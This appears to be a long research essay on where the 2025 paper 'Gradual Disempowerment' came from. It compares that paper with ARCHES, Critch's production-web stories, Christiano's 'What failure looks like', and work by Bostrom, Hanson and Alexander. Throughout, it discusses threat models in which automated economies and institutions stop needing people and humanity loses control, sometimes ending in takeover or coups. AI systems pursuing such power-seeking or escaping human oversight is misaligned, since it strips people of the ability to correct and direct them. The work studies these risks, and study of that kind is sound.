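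Critch and Krueger came closer in 2020. In their displacement scenario, people have nothing left to trade, and the machine companies would have to look after them "for reasons not driven by the humans' economic output". The phrase implies that economic output can protect people while companies still need it, but they do not develop this into a general account of why companies behave as they do. In the production web Critch described a year later, companies stop benefiting people once there is "no further need" to appease them.

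The closest statement is in the 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, who wrote that companies in a closed production web had "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". Kulveit and colleagues quote this passage. Employers have a production-driven incentive to keep workers alive and able to work, and sellers have a consumption-driven incentive to keep customers alive and able to pay. Companies that trade only with one another have neither incentive. The passage already contains the main point of implicit alignment as it applies to companies.

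Critch and Russell apply the argument about dependence on people only to companies. They do not argue, as "Gradual Disempowerment" does, that governments respect citizens because they need taxes and soldiers, or that a culture does limited harm because it needs living followers. They also tie the loss of the incentive to serve people to a particular event, when the web of companies closes and no longer needs them. In the 2025 paper, people can lose influence as machines take over each kind of work, long before any part of the economy can do without people. "Gradual Disempowerment" also uses dependence to explain why institutions work tolerably well today, whereas Critch and Russell mention it only to explain why the companies become harmful.

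The economic argument becomes more exact from 2020 to 2023, and the 2025 paper states it more generally. This would be expected if the later authors had built on the earlier work, but anyone thinking hard about automation could also have seen that a company has less reason to please people it does not need. The extension to culture and the state is harder to trace to ARCHES or Critch, because neither offers a version of it.

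### Culture and the state

Some of the material about culture had already appeared in discussions of Christiano's work. In a comment under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai suggested that AI might be so effective at spreading ideas as weapons that all humans became "effectively insane". Christiano considered this a different kind of problem from the one he was describing, but Wei Dai saw it as an extreme case of AI getting what people can measure. Jan Kulveit commented on the same essay, so he may well have seen the exchange, but Wei Dai's one-line suggestion did not amount to a theory of how culture changes.

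In the fast version of the production web in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, wealth changes both culture and politics. The automated organisations publish favourable news, and they give homeowners cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to discourage them from supporting regulation. Some religious leaders declare the new abundance a miracle, which makes opposition harder to organise. Critch's 2021 story therefore already contains part of the 2025 claim that one system can corrupt another. But his organisations shape public opinion for their own commercial ends, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think culture could also drift when nobody is trying to change it.

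The 2025 paper's clearest addition is in the row on states. In the earlier stories, governments are too slow, too dependent on AI or too keen on growth to protect the public. The 2025 paper describes a government that may be highly effective but no longer has much reason to care what the public wants. Nothing in ARCHES, Christiano's stories or Critch's production web resembles its argument about taxation, so that argument probably came from elsewhere.

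### The final outcome

Critch and Krueger left out futures in which people survive but do not flourish, partly because they did not expect most readers to call these existential risks. Kulveit and colleagues include them and argue that losing the ability to direct the world's resources would waste an enormous part of humanity's potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level. They add that people need substantial resources to flourish, so permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction too.

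The slow part of Christiano's essay has the ending most similar to that of the 2025 paper. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) pointed out that AI does not directly cause extinction in this story. It is an existential risk only if the world gets stuck in a bad state, and Christiano had not made clear how likely that was or how bad the state would be. The 2025 paper also has to answer these questions.

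Implicit alignment partly explains why people would struggle to regain their influence. They would need money, votes, strikes or the threat of revolt, all of which would have lost much of their force. How severe the outcome would be is hard to judge, because "Gradual Disempowerment" describes futures ranging from comfortable irrelevance to starvation.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman had given a reason to doubt that the comfortable version would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo most of the damage. If they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one extreme or the other, and if he was right, relative disempowerment would be a brief stage.

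### What the 2025 paper left behind

The 2025 paper does not use the term *prepotence*, which would not fit its argument well because it means that even a united humanity could not stop the change. During much of a gradual disempowerment, people acting together probably could stop it, but companies, governments and individuals each gain by continuing.

Critch and Krueger described a related possibility, which they called *extinctive AI*. People cannot stop such AI from transforming the Earth, and they go extinct even though they could have prevented their extinction at every stage. Critch and Krueger thought this category might be very important, but set it aside because they expected prepotent AI to make the Earth unsurvivable by default. If they had pursued it, ARCHES might have explained more fully how people with the power to save themselves fail to use it, which is a large part of the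 2025 argument.

Without the concept of prepotence, the 2025 paper also lacks a definite point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues describe an effectively irreversible loss of influence but give no test for when it has become irreversible. They list how to find such thresholds among their research questions.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also omits the delegation categories. They cover people who hand tasks to machines, but a clerk who loses her job to software or a citizen of an automated state may never have delegated anything. Dividing society into economy, culture and state makes it easier to describe what these people lose. The paper keeps the warning behind the multiplicity thesis, that success with individual AI systems may leave society as a whole in danger.

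"Gradual Disempowerment" also drops ARCHES's catalogue of 29 technical research directions. It calls for technical research but offers no mathematical problems comparable to human-compatible equilibria. Its proposed fields of study include economics, political science, sociology and anthropology.

### Remedies

Some of the older proposals have close counterparts in the 2025 paper. Critch and Krueger wanted societies to detect enfeeblement by measuring abilities such as attention and numeracy. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure influence through AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. The first research direction in ARCHES concerns AI that people can understand, and "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable, so that people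 can still navigate law and science.

The most specific parallel concerns economic displacement. ARCHES proposes ways to keep both humans and human-aligned AI systems economically relevant. "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and compete at machine speed. Both would use AI to preserve a role for people who could not compete alone, though the 2025 paper applies the idea to society in general.

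Other proposals in "Gradual Disempowerment" rely much more on law and politics. They include limits on what AI systems may own, human oversight of critical decisions, faster and more representative democracy, and social norms against overly autonomous AI. Critch's 2021 essay had also looked beyond individual machines, to less intense competition and more cooperative dealings between companies. Kulveit and colleagues face the same problem of competition, but between countries. A nation that gives up some of the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may become weaker than one that does not, so they think such limits would need international coordination and would serve mostly as stopgaps.

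The most ambitious proposal in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and machines responsive to human values. Critch had reported a similar idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, drawn from conversations with Stuart Russell, who thought that a technological society as a whole must learn what people want if it is to remain good for them. Neither text explains how a society could do this.

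One of the more practical remedies in "Gradual Disempowerment" conflicts with the paper's own argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively, both to give people an income and to subsidise human work in important sectors. But they also compare a government that relies on such a tax to a rentier state. Subsidised jobs would not restore workers' leverage either, because the government could end the subsidies and lose almost no revenue. They recognise that economic remedies can shift the burden onto the state, and they concede that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

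## What the 2025 paper cites, and for what

The similarities between "Gradual Disempowerment" and the earlier texts could come from borrowing or from people independently thinking along the same lines. The paper's citations help a little in telling these apart, because they show which works it credits and where. Citations in its Related Work section usually point readers to similar work, while a work cited in the middle of an argument is normally one that the next step relies on.

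In the version of January 2025, the works that matter most here appear as follows:

| Work | Where the authors cite it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell (2023) | Introduction and Related Work | A taxonomy with a category that "matches ours" |
| Christiano (2019) | The economic argument, and a later discussion | Support for one step, then a comparison |
| ARCHES (2020) | Related Work | One general sentence on the side effects of many interacting AI systems |
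| Critch (2024) | Related Work | A similar view |
| Critch's essay on RAAPs (2021) | Nowhere | – |
| Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) | Conclusion | Work that the paper generalises |
| Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) | Conclusion | Work that the paper generalises |

### One sentence on ARCHES

The first half of the sentence on ARCHES follows the wording of the report's abstract, and someone who had read only the abstract could have written it. But ARCHES and the 2025 paper share an author, so the wording is weak evidence of how well the 2025 team knew the report.

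The second half, on side effects, touches a theme that recurs throughout ARCHES, usually as a warning attached to another topic. Critch and Krueger gave each of their 29 research directions a passage headed "Consideration of Side Effects", about the harm the research might do if people used it carelessly or too early. They said that including only harmless research would have left them with "a very empty document". They warn, for example, that research that teaches machines to cooperate could lead to runaway machine economies.

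In the ARCHES table of contents, research on one person and one AI system runs from page 37 to page 62. Research on many people and many systems starts on page 95 and ends by page 103, so it gets roughly a third as much space. The danger of interacting systems also underlies the multiplicity thesis and the risk of uncoordinated development, so "Gradual Disempowerment" is not citing a stray remark. But the theme is so broad that anyone who had worried about the 2010 flash crash would recognise it.

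The sentence does not mention the displacement scenario, which is the part of ARCHES most like the 2025 argument. If the authors had started from that scenario, they could easily have said so here. They may have left it out partly because ARCHES is an awkward source for a paper meant to persuade people of a danger. Critch and Krueger wrote that their main goal was not to argue that existential risk from AI is likely, and that they did not mean their scenarios as predictions. A later author could cite them for the possibility of a machine economy that leaves people out, but not for evidence that one is coming.

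### More credit for the 2023 paper

"Gradual Disempowerment" cites only one text by Critch in its introduction, the taxonomy he wrote with Russell. Much of that introduction distinguishes the paper from the usual fear of a sudden takeover, for which it cites Joseph Carlsmith and also Richard Ngo and colleagues. The paper doesn't cite ARCHES until after its main argument.

"Matches ours" means that the two categories agree. A writer crediting a source would more naturally write "we build on" or "we adopt", but people also write "matches ours" about ideas they absorbed years earlier and no longer think of as borrowed.

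"Gradual Disempowerment" also quotes Critch and Russell's sentence about the incentives of companies in a closed production web, so at least one of its authors had read the 2023 paper carefully before it was finished. The quotation doesn't show whether that person read the 2023 paper before or after working out implicit alignment.

All six types in the 2023 taxonomy have at least a rough counterpart in ARCHES, published three years earlier, so "Gradual Disempowerment" could have cited ARCHES for a similar category, whichever type was meant. It cites the 2023 paper instead, which includes a full story and describes people becoming "disempowered". This choice makes it more likely that its authors were working from the 2023 paper as they wrote. It also means that some ideas from ARCHES could have reached them through that paper.

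Critch's 2024 post on industrial dehumanization appeared only about three months before "Gradual Disempowerment". Unless the paper was written very quickly, the post came too late to supply its main argument, so one would expect to find the post cited in Related Work.

### Christiano, with a mistake

Of the earlier texts on AI catastrophe in the table, "Gradual Disempowerment" cites only Christiano's 2019 essay to support a step in its argument. This is a little surprising, because his diagnosis differs most from the paper's. But the paper could use one of his observations about the economy without relying on the rest.

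"Gradual Disempowerment" returns to Christiano's essay later and wrongly says that he argues sudden disempowerment is unlikely. The second half of his essay is a story about sudden disempowerment. A reader pointed out the error on LessWrong after the paper appeared, explaining that Christiano doubted an AI system would take its makers by surprise, which leaves plenty of room for a sudden loss of control to machines already known to be powerful. Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, agreed and promised to fix the summary.

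Kulveit had commented on both halves of Christiano's essay years before, so at least one author had known what was in it. Either he did not write the summary or he had forgotten the details. The same could be true of Krueger and the vague sentence on ARCHES, which he clearly knew well. The sentence does not show how much he had told the other five authors.

### The essay that is not there

"Gradual Disempowerment" does not cite Critch's 2021 essay on robust agent-agnostic processes, although that essay gave the first full account of the production web. It takes the idea from Critch and Russell instead.

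One ordinary explanation for the omission is that Critch and Russell had retold the story in a formal paper in 2023, and researchers often cite only the latest version of a work. The 2023 citation may have been meant to cover the earlier essay too. A preference for formal publications would not explain the omission, because "Gradual Disempowerment" cites Christiano's 2019 essay and Critch's 2024 post, which are both forum posts.

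That would account for the story but not for the theory of RAAPs that came with it. If the authors had learned their similar points about competition from the essay, it would have been natural to cite it when explaining why firms and governments keep automating. But competitive pressure is such a common idea that they hardly needed to get it from Critch.

There is better evidence that "Gradual Disempowerment" was written without consulting Critch's 2021 essay and its comments. Readers of the 2025 paper objected, much as Christiano had to Critch, that aligned AI would help its owners avoid being disempowered. One of its authors called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. People developing Critch's argument from the 2021 discussion would probably have had an answer ready, since the objection takes up so much of that discussion. They might still have left the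 answer out for lack of space, or because they thought their account of institutions already dealt with it.

### The works the authors say they generalise

"Gradual Disempowerment" says in its conclusion that it generalises two earlier works, neither of them by Critch, Krueger or Christiano. One, by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018), is about what AI could do to incomes and employment. The other, "Machine Culture" by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues (2023), is about how intelligent machines change the way culture develops.

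"Gradual Disempowerment" largely extends earlier arguments about single cases to human institutions in general. Korinek and Stiglitz deal with the economy, Brinkmann and colleagues deal with culture, and the paper treats both as examples of institutions that may come to need people less. The third part of its argument, about states that no longer depend on taxpayers and soldiers, draws instead on research into oil-rich governments.

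This is the closest "Gradual Disempowerment" comes to saying which earlier work it descends from, and it suggests a source other than ARCHES. It deserves some suspicion, because people often write a conclusion last, when they are deciding how to present a finished argument. An economics paper co-written by a Nobel laureate is also a more respectable source than a forum post about companies that run out of uses for humans. Still, the passage may be a sincere description of how the argument relates to other research, rather than the order in which that research was read.

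"Gradual Disempowerment" could still have claimed to extend Critch and Russell's account of companies to culture and the state, which would accurately describe how the two arguments compare. Instead, it says only that its argument matches theirs, and it describes itself as generalising work on income and culture.

### The conference version

Kulveit and colleagues' eleven-page paper was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Its original title described its subject as "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", while the new title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, states its conclusion.

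The abstract contrasts gradual disempowerment with "the abrupt takeover scenarios commonly discussed in AI safety". Readers who know only this sentence could easily think nobody had written about a slow loss of control before. The abstract also uses the word "developing" for its treatment of the concept, which could mean inventing it or taking it further. It names no earlier work, though abstracts rarely do.

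In the plain-language summary for the conference, Kulveit and colleagues still say that they "survey related discussions". This is weak evidence about the shorter paper's contents, because they had already posted the same text on LessWrong with the original. The new title, abstract and summary don't make ARCHES more central to the argument or acknowledge a debt to Critch.

### Who cites whom

In order of date, the links among the texts are these:

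- **ARCHES (June 2020)** cites other work by Christiano but not his 2019 essay.
- **Critch's essay on research areas (November 2020)** names ARCHES as the source of most of its author's views.
- **Critch's essay on RAAPs (March 2021)** cites ARCHES, follows on from his November essay, and plays on Christiano's title.
- **Christiano's second story (April 2021)** mentions the RAAP essay but not ARCHES.
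- **Critch and Russell (2023)** cite neither ARCHES nor the RAAP essay.
- **Critch's post on industrial dehumanization (October 2024)** names the 2023 paper and the RAAP essay but not ARCHES.
- **"Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025)** cites Christiano's 2019 essay, ARCHES, the 2023 paper and the October 2024 post, but not the RAAP essay.
- **Critch and Tsimerman (2025)** cite "Gradual Disempowerment".

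A reader of the 2025 paper could reach the displacement scenario in three steps, by following references to the 2024 post, then to the RAAP essay, and then to Type 2b in ARCHES. Nothing suggests that the paper's authors took this route. Following references through the 2023 paper does not lead as far back as ARCHES.

Critch's own recent writing would therefore not have led directly to ARCHES. "Gradual Disempowerment" most likely cites the report because Krueger co-wrote both, or because another co-author already knew the field. It might well have cited ARCHES even if the report had contributed nothing to its argument.

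### Noticed late, or too familiar to cite

"Gradual Disempowerment" cites ARCHES, the 2023 paper and Critch's latest post mostly in Related Work, though it mentions Critch and Russell earlier. We would expect this if the authors worked out their argument and then looked for similar writing. That would also explain why they describe ARCHES in such general terms.

But somebody who has held an idea for years may not think to cite a source each time it comes up. Krueger had been thinking about these risks since at least 2020, and could have brought parts of ARCHES into a conversation without naming the report. His co-authors might then have known an idea as something Krueger said. He would have added the report when writing Related Work, because that section is the usual place to cite earlier work. Critch and Krueger did something similar in ARCHES, where they left the comparison with other safety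 agendas to a section near the end called "Further reading".

The placement of the citation should make descent from ARCHES somewhat less likely, but not by much. Suppose that authors who took their main idea from an earlier text would mention it only in Related Work 30% of the time, and that authors who had merely noticed a likeness would do so 75% of the time. These figures are invented. They would turn an even chance of descent into about 29%:

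$$\frac{0.30}{0.75}=0.4,\qquad \frac{0.4}{1+0.4}\approx 0.29$$

The two percentages are probably closer together when the report and the paper share an author, because he might treat his own report as background in either case. If the percentages were equal, the placement would not be evidence either way.

Such citation figures don't deserve much weight, because Critch and Russell's paper descends closely from ARCHES without citing it. Their paper is plainly closer to ARCHES than "Gradual Disempowerment" is, though citations alone would suggest the opposite.

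## Shared authors and what they say about the paper's origin

David Krueger is the only person who co-wrote both ARCHES and "Gradual Disempowerment". He is the second of two authors on the 2020 report and the fifth of six on the 2025 paper. The citations can't establish how much he brought from ARCHES to the later paper. His co-authors' accounts of how they came to the subject are slightly better evidence.

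### Krueger's place in each text

Machine-learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work first, and often list a senior researcher who guided it last. "Gradual Disempowerment" marks Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas as equal contributors and names Kulveit as the author to contact. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, is listed last. The July 2025 conference version has the same author order.

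Krueger is listed fifth of six authors, which suggests that he joined a project others were leading. If he had set out to extend ARCHES and recruited the other five, he would probably be listed first or last. But author order reflects who did the work more than who had the ideas, so he might also be listed fifth if he had suggested the central idea and then read two drafts.

Critch, not Krueger, was the lead author on ARCHES, and he later developed the displacement scenario in his own essays. Krueger's name on ARCHES doesn't show that he wrote its page on economic displacement or thought it especially important. For the idea to have reached the 2025 paper through him, he would have had to remember that page for more than four years and raise it while his co-authors were still working out their argument.

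David Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and "Gradual Disempowerment", so at least one of the 2025 paper's six authors knew the earlier report well.

Krueger's writing and talks from 2020 to 2025 could help show whether he brought the argument to "Gradual Disempowerment". If, for example, he gave a lecture in 2022 on why governments look after citizens whose taxes they need, he would be a likely source of the paper's main idea, though he would not necessarily have got it from ARCHES, which has no such argument about governments. A lecture about companies that trade only with one another would be much more direct evidence of a link to ARCHES. A general warning about competition between AI developers would hardly help, since so many people were giving one.

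### The other authors and whom they knew

The six authors gave seven affiliations between them:

| Author | Affiliation on the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | ACS research group, Charles University, Prague |
| Raymond Douglas | Telic Research |
| Nora Ammann | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British government funder); ACS research group |
| Deger Turan | AI Objectives Institute; Metaculus (a forecasting site) |
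| David Krueger | University of Montréal |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto |

Two of the six authors belonged to the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), whose name suggests an interest in more than one person with one machine. None of the six listed an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch worked when he wrote ARCHES. This is only slight evidence against direct descent from ARCHES, because researchers in this field often work with people at other institutions, as Critch and Krueger did.

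In the LessWrong discussion of "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit recalls talking with Paul Christiano "many years ago" about what he calls *self-unalignment*, the subject of an essay he wrote before the paper. The term refers to conflicts among one person's own wishes. For example, someone may want to spend less time on her phone and also want to keep scrolling, so an AI system that serves her has to give one wish more weight. If each AI system then helps to train a more capable one, as Christiano had proposed, these choices could accumulate until the last system pursues something she would hate. Kulveit thought the process could end almost anywhere, and he remembers Christiano disagreeing.

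This conversation shows that Kulveit doubted for years whether aligning each machine with its user would be enough, and that he formed or tested this doubt in an argument with Christiano. But they were discussing how a single person can be confused about what they want. The 2025 argument is about institutions that no longer need workers, and it would apply even if people knew exactly what they wanted. The conversation is therefore a likely source of Kulveit's general scepticism, but an unlikely source of the idea of implicit alignment.

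### Whom the paper thanks

"Gradual Disempowerment" thanks neither Critch nor Christiano in its acknowledgements, whereas ARCHES thanks Christiano for a long conversation. If Critch had commented on a draft of the 2025 paper, it would probably have named him, because academics are usually generous with thanks and he was well known in the field. But the list of names begins with "including", so it may omit people who were consulted.

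Acknowledgements don't normally cover books and essays either. A writer who learned the whole idea from ARCHES in 2020 would cite the report, as the paper does, but would have no reason to thank Critch for writing it. His absence from the acknowledgements is therefore evidence that he did not help with this paper, but very weak evidence about whether he had influenced any of its authors earlier.

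Carl Shulman, who is on the list, took part in the older discussion by arguing with Christiano in the comments on *What failure looks like*. The 2025 authors could have heard about that debate from him, though Kulveit had commented on the same essay himself.

### Kulveit's year and a half

Kulveit described working on the paper in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, posted on LessWrong in February 2025. He says he had "numerous conversations" about these risks over the previous year and a half, or since about August 2023. He adds that the account is his own and that his co-authors had not agreed to it, although when they compared notes, they had sometimes noticed the same reactions in other people.

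This confirms that Critch's post of October 2024 came too late to give Kulveit the idea. The taxonomy by Critch and Russell could still have influenced him, since it appeared in June 2023, about two months before the period he describes. ARCHES is older, so the date leaves even more room for its influence. Kulveit was also dating his conversations about the idea, and he may have had it for some time before he began to discuss it widely.

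Most of the post is about how people avoided the argument. When Kulveit told them that workers would lose their economic power, they replied that the state would redistribute wealth. When he said that the state would also need people less, they appealed to democratic values and culture. When he explained how culture might drift, they went back to the economy or the state. He calls this a shell game. It was especially common among specialists in one of the three areas, who tended to assume that another area would solve the problem.

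The paper is arranged around the same three areas. The conversations may have given it this structure, but Kulveit does not say so. The influence could also have run the other way, since someone who had already divided society into three parts would sort objections the same way. If the conversations did produce the structure, they would explain a feature of the paper that has no counterpart in ARCHES.

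Kulveit also objects to people who reduce the paper to an older story. His two examples are calling it a "multipolar scenario" and saying "so you are retelling Paul's story about influence-seeking patterns". He regards both as ways to stop thinking about the argument.

He denies only that the arguments are the same. He could have learned a good deal from Christiano's essay and still be annoyed when readers say he merely repeated it. His example also comes from the half of the essay that describes a sudden catastrophe, while the 2025 paper more closely resembles the half that describes a slow one. He also had a practical reason to stress the differences, because he was trying to get people to take the paper seriously as something new.

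The post does not mention Krueger or ARCHES, or name any text as the starting point. This is unsurprising, since the post is about other people's reactions. Only one of the two equal contributors wrote it, and the other, Douglas, may have come to the project differently.

### Duvenaud's question

Duvenaud's account is more useful in one respect. He probably gave it before the paper came out, so he could not yet have been responding to readers who called the paper unoriginal. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, interviewed him at an alignment workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. The transcript gives no recording date, but Duvenaud says that about a week and a half earlier Critch had published an essay on why he no longer considered technical alignment especially neglected. Duvenaud probably meant Critch's post of October 2024. If so, the interview took place in late October, about three months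 before the paper appeared.

He had begun to work on AI safety around 2017 with his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse, and had just finished a year and a half at the AI company Anthropic. He says he had been asking people working on technical safety for longer than that what the plan was if they succeeded. Everyone would presumably lose their jobs and be in the awkward position where "our civilization doesn't actually need us". There would even be reasons to push people gradually aside. He compares humans in such a world to the residents of an old people's home. Nobody wishes them any harm, but they occupy resources that others could use more productively.

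This is very close to the main idea of the 2025 paper, in plain words and without the theory of institutions. If Duvenaud remembered the timing correctly, he was asking his question before the spring of 2023, and so before Critch and Russell published their taxonomy. ARCHES and Critch's essay on the production web were already available, and the people he questioned were among those most likely to have read both. Duvenaud mentions neither work and doesn't say what first made him ask. He might have arrived at the worry alone or put it together from the answers he got.

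His remark about Critch's essay shows that he followed Critch's work. He took the essay to imply that the question of what to do after building highly capable AI was much more neglected, and he agreed. But he mentions the essay to support a concern he says he had held for years, so the concern can't have come from the essay.

Filan then raised the objection that people would own the AI systems and could tell them to prevent anything bad. Duvenaud responded with an analogy to humans who devote themselves to monkeys' welfare and understand it perfectly. These humans may win parks for the monkeys, but they are less productive than entrepreneurs, and their share of society's resources will not grow. When land becomes scarce, they have to tell families that they cannot build homes in the park because it belongs to the monkeys. He thought that aligned AI systems that speak for humans would be in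 the same position, and that competition would push them aside too, only more slowly.

Critch had given Christiano a similar answer in 2021. Duvenaud may have known of that exchange or thought of the reply himself, but either way he had an answer to the objection before the paper appeared. The paper's failure to address the objection directly is therefore weaker evidence that its authors had never seen the 2021 discussion.

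After the paper came out, Duvenaud gave a longer interview to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that runs a podcast. In it, he says that Kulveit "pushed for" the paper's argument about culture and developed it. To explain that argument, he cites Richard Dawkins's idea that beliefs and habits copy themselves from person to person, and the economist Robin Hanson's worry that modern culture is drifting because societies with harmful customs no longer die out as they used to.

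His credit to Kulveit fits the comparison of the texts, since ARCHES says little about culture and the argument about culture came from Kulveit, who did not co-write ARCHES. The credit does not show who supplied the economic argument, which is the part most like ARCHES.

Duvenaud has continued to work on the subject. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, says he also organised a workshop called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", about what kinds of society could last once AI can do all human work. This makes it less likely that he joined the paper late just to add a professor's name to other people's argument, though he could have joined late and become interested in the subject through the paper.

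### Closer to ARCHES in conversation than in print

Some of the authors' informal remarks are closer to ARCHES than the paper is. ARCHES treats economic displacement as a cause of catastrophe, while the 2025 paper treats the loss of influence as a catastrophe in itself. Yet one of the paper's authors, replying to a reader on Kulveit and colleagues' LessWrong post, said "a decent part" of the reason for being interested in gradual disempowerment was that it makes a takeover more likely, much as races do. Kulveit says in his February post that gradual disempowerment raises the risk of coups. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects a period of gradual loss to end in a coup or some other fast seizure of power.

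The comparison with races closely resembles one in ARCHES, which puts the two dangers side by side for the same reason. But people who study takeovers would naturally ask whether a weakened public makes a takeover easier, so borrowing isn't needed to explain the resemblance.

Spoken versions of the argument were also circulating outside the team. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, who had not read the paper, reports hearing what seemed to be similar arguments from someone called William Brandon in October 2024. The commenter worked on technical alignment and thought the arguments fell outside earlier thinking about AI risk. Brandon might have heard about the paper while it was being written, or reached the idea separately. If the argument could seem new to a specialist in 2024, Krueger's five co-authors may not have absorbed it from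 ARCHES either.

Kulveit and Duvenaud each describe a concern they had been discussing well before the paper. In these accounts, neither traces the concern to Krueger or says when he joined or what the draft contained at that point. A dated early outline or a message inviting him to take part would be much better evidence of his influence than his place in the author list.

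## Routes to the same concern that do not pass through ARCHES

For years before ARCHES came out in June 2020, people interested in AI had been reading about economies that grow without benefiting humans. Krueger's five co-authors could have come across this concern in that writing, in the social sciences, or in earlier work by some of them. Each of these sources could have supplied some of the 2025 paper's six claims, but none contains the whole argument.

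### Bostrom and Hanson on losing slowly

Almost two decades before ARCHES, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word *whimper* in *Existential Risks* (2002) for a future in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses what people value. In the version that worried him most, the cause is evolution. Machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition could change a population of them far faster than it changes humans. Some of these minds, which Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things that earn them nothing. Others would put everything into growth, and over time they would own more and more of the world.

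Suppose, with invented figures, that the two groups start with equal wealth, which grows by 9% a year for the hobbyists and 10% for the others. After $t$ years the hobbyists' share is

$$s(t)=\frac{1.09^{t}}{1.09^{t}+1.10^{t}}$$

This is about 29% after a century and about 1% after five centuries, although the hobbyists have become richer every year. Bostrom says such a group is outcompeted only in a relative sense. A group outcompeted in the absolute sense owns less and less until it dies out. He thought nearly perfect property rights would keep the hobbyists' decline relative, and he feared that without such rights it would be absolute.

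"Gradual Disempowerment" divides disempowerment into relative and absolute in much the same way. The distinction can't have come from ARCHES, which deals only with extinction. It could have come from Bostrom, but he need not be the source, since economists have long separated relative from absolute poverty.

Bostrom also argued that if a society taxed the growth-seekers to help the hobbyists, a rival that didn't would eventually outcompete it. He concluded that the only solution might be a *singleton*, a single decision-making body at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. Kulveit and colleagues also conclude that no country can safely protect its citizens' influence on its own, but they ask only for international coordination.

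*Existential Risks* could therefore have supplied much of the paper's sixth claim, about where the drift ends, but it offers little on how the drift begins. Bostrom's hobbyists live in a posthuman world, and he doesn't ask why companies or governments look after people.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* comes closer to the present economy by comparing workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. He noted that people, unlike horses, own capital and could live on the income from it. In the same chapter he imagined a society of economic and technical marvels with no conscious being left to enjoy them, "a Disneyland with no children". This is a more extreme loss than the one in the 2025 paper, where people may still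 be alive and comfortable.

Both ARCHES and "Gradual Disempowerment" cite *Superintelligence*, and ARCHES thanks Bostrom for a long conversation. If the book were a common source for the two arguments, they should cite it at matching points, but they don't. ARCHES cites it when discussing fatal deployments and races between developers. The 2025 paper's introduction lists it among works warning that AI could be a large-scale danger, a point for which almost anyone writing on the subject would cite it.

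The economist Robin Hanson gave a more detailed account of people on the margins in *The Age of Em* (2016). In the world he describes, computer emulations of human brains, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Because copying ems is cheap, competition pushes their wages close to the cost of running them. Ordinary humans retire and live on their investments, if they have any. They are a small part of a fast-growing economy that they no longer run, which is relative disempowerment in economic life. Hanson expected property rights to protect them, at least for a while.

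ARCHES cites this book too, but in a passage about whether an emulated person counts as human.

### The ascended economy

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is a better candidate for a common source. Alexander had suggested in a review of Hanson's book that economic activity might drift out of human control altogether. Readers doubted this, and he defended the idea in *Ascended Economy?*, which he described as "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land.

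Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each change makes it more profitable. Later an automated fund owns the company, which sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

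He then reduces the idea to two companies, a steelmaker that needs mining robots and a manufacturer of those robots that needs steel. Each accepts payment in the other's product, so they could expand together for ever without a human customer.

| | *Ascended Economy?* (2016) | Displacement scenario in ARCHES (2020) | First production web story (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How companies lose their people | Each replacement raises profits | Machines replace workers, and autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions | Managers adopt software that can do their jobs |
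| How the economy becomes self-sufficient | By accident, or through small distortions that add up | Automated mining, oil and forestry companies supply the rest | Automated companies find it faster to trade with one another |
| Who owns the companies | Automated funds, with humans perhaps behind them | Not explained | Boards that can no longer follow what happens |
| Why governments don't stop it | Companies run online across borders and find loopholes | Machines have replaced human institutions | Regulators lose the paper trail and courts find no victim |
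| What harms people | Side effects of business | Waste and use of resources | Loss of farmland, water and oxygen |
| What might protect people | Shares in the economy for every citizen | Something like social assistance from the companies | Nothing, once the companies need not please anyone |

All three versions share an unusual combination of features, in which automated companies control their own raw materials, trade in a closed circle, and harm people as a side effect. The idealists in ARCHES, who set up autonomous corporations to make finance more transparent, also resemble the enthusiasts for leaderless investment funds whom Alexander discusses. But such funds were in the news in 2016, so Critch and Krueger could have known about them without reading him.

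The largest difference is in how companies could come to form a closed loop, trading only with one another. Alexander argued that the first companies must sell to humans and the next ones must sell to those companies, so every company ultimately serves a human customer, and nobody would pay to build a closed loop on purpose. He could imagine one forming by accident, and he pointed to two pricing programs that had bid a book about fly genetics up to more than $20 million. Small distortions might also add up. If each company passed on 99% of what the one below it wanted, a company a hundred steps from the nearest human would serve only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original purpose. The hundred layers are Alexander's example, but the 99% is a figure invented here for illustration.

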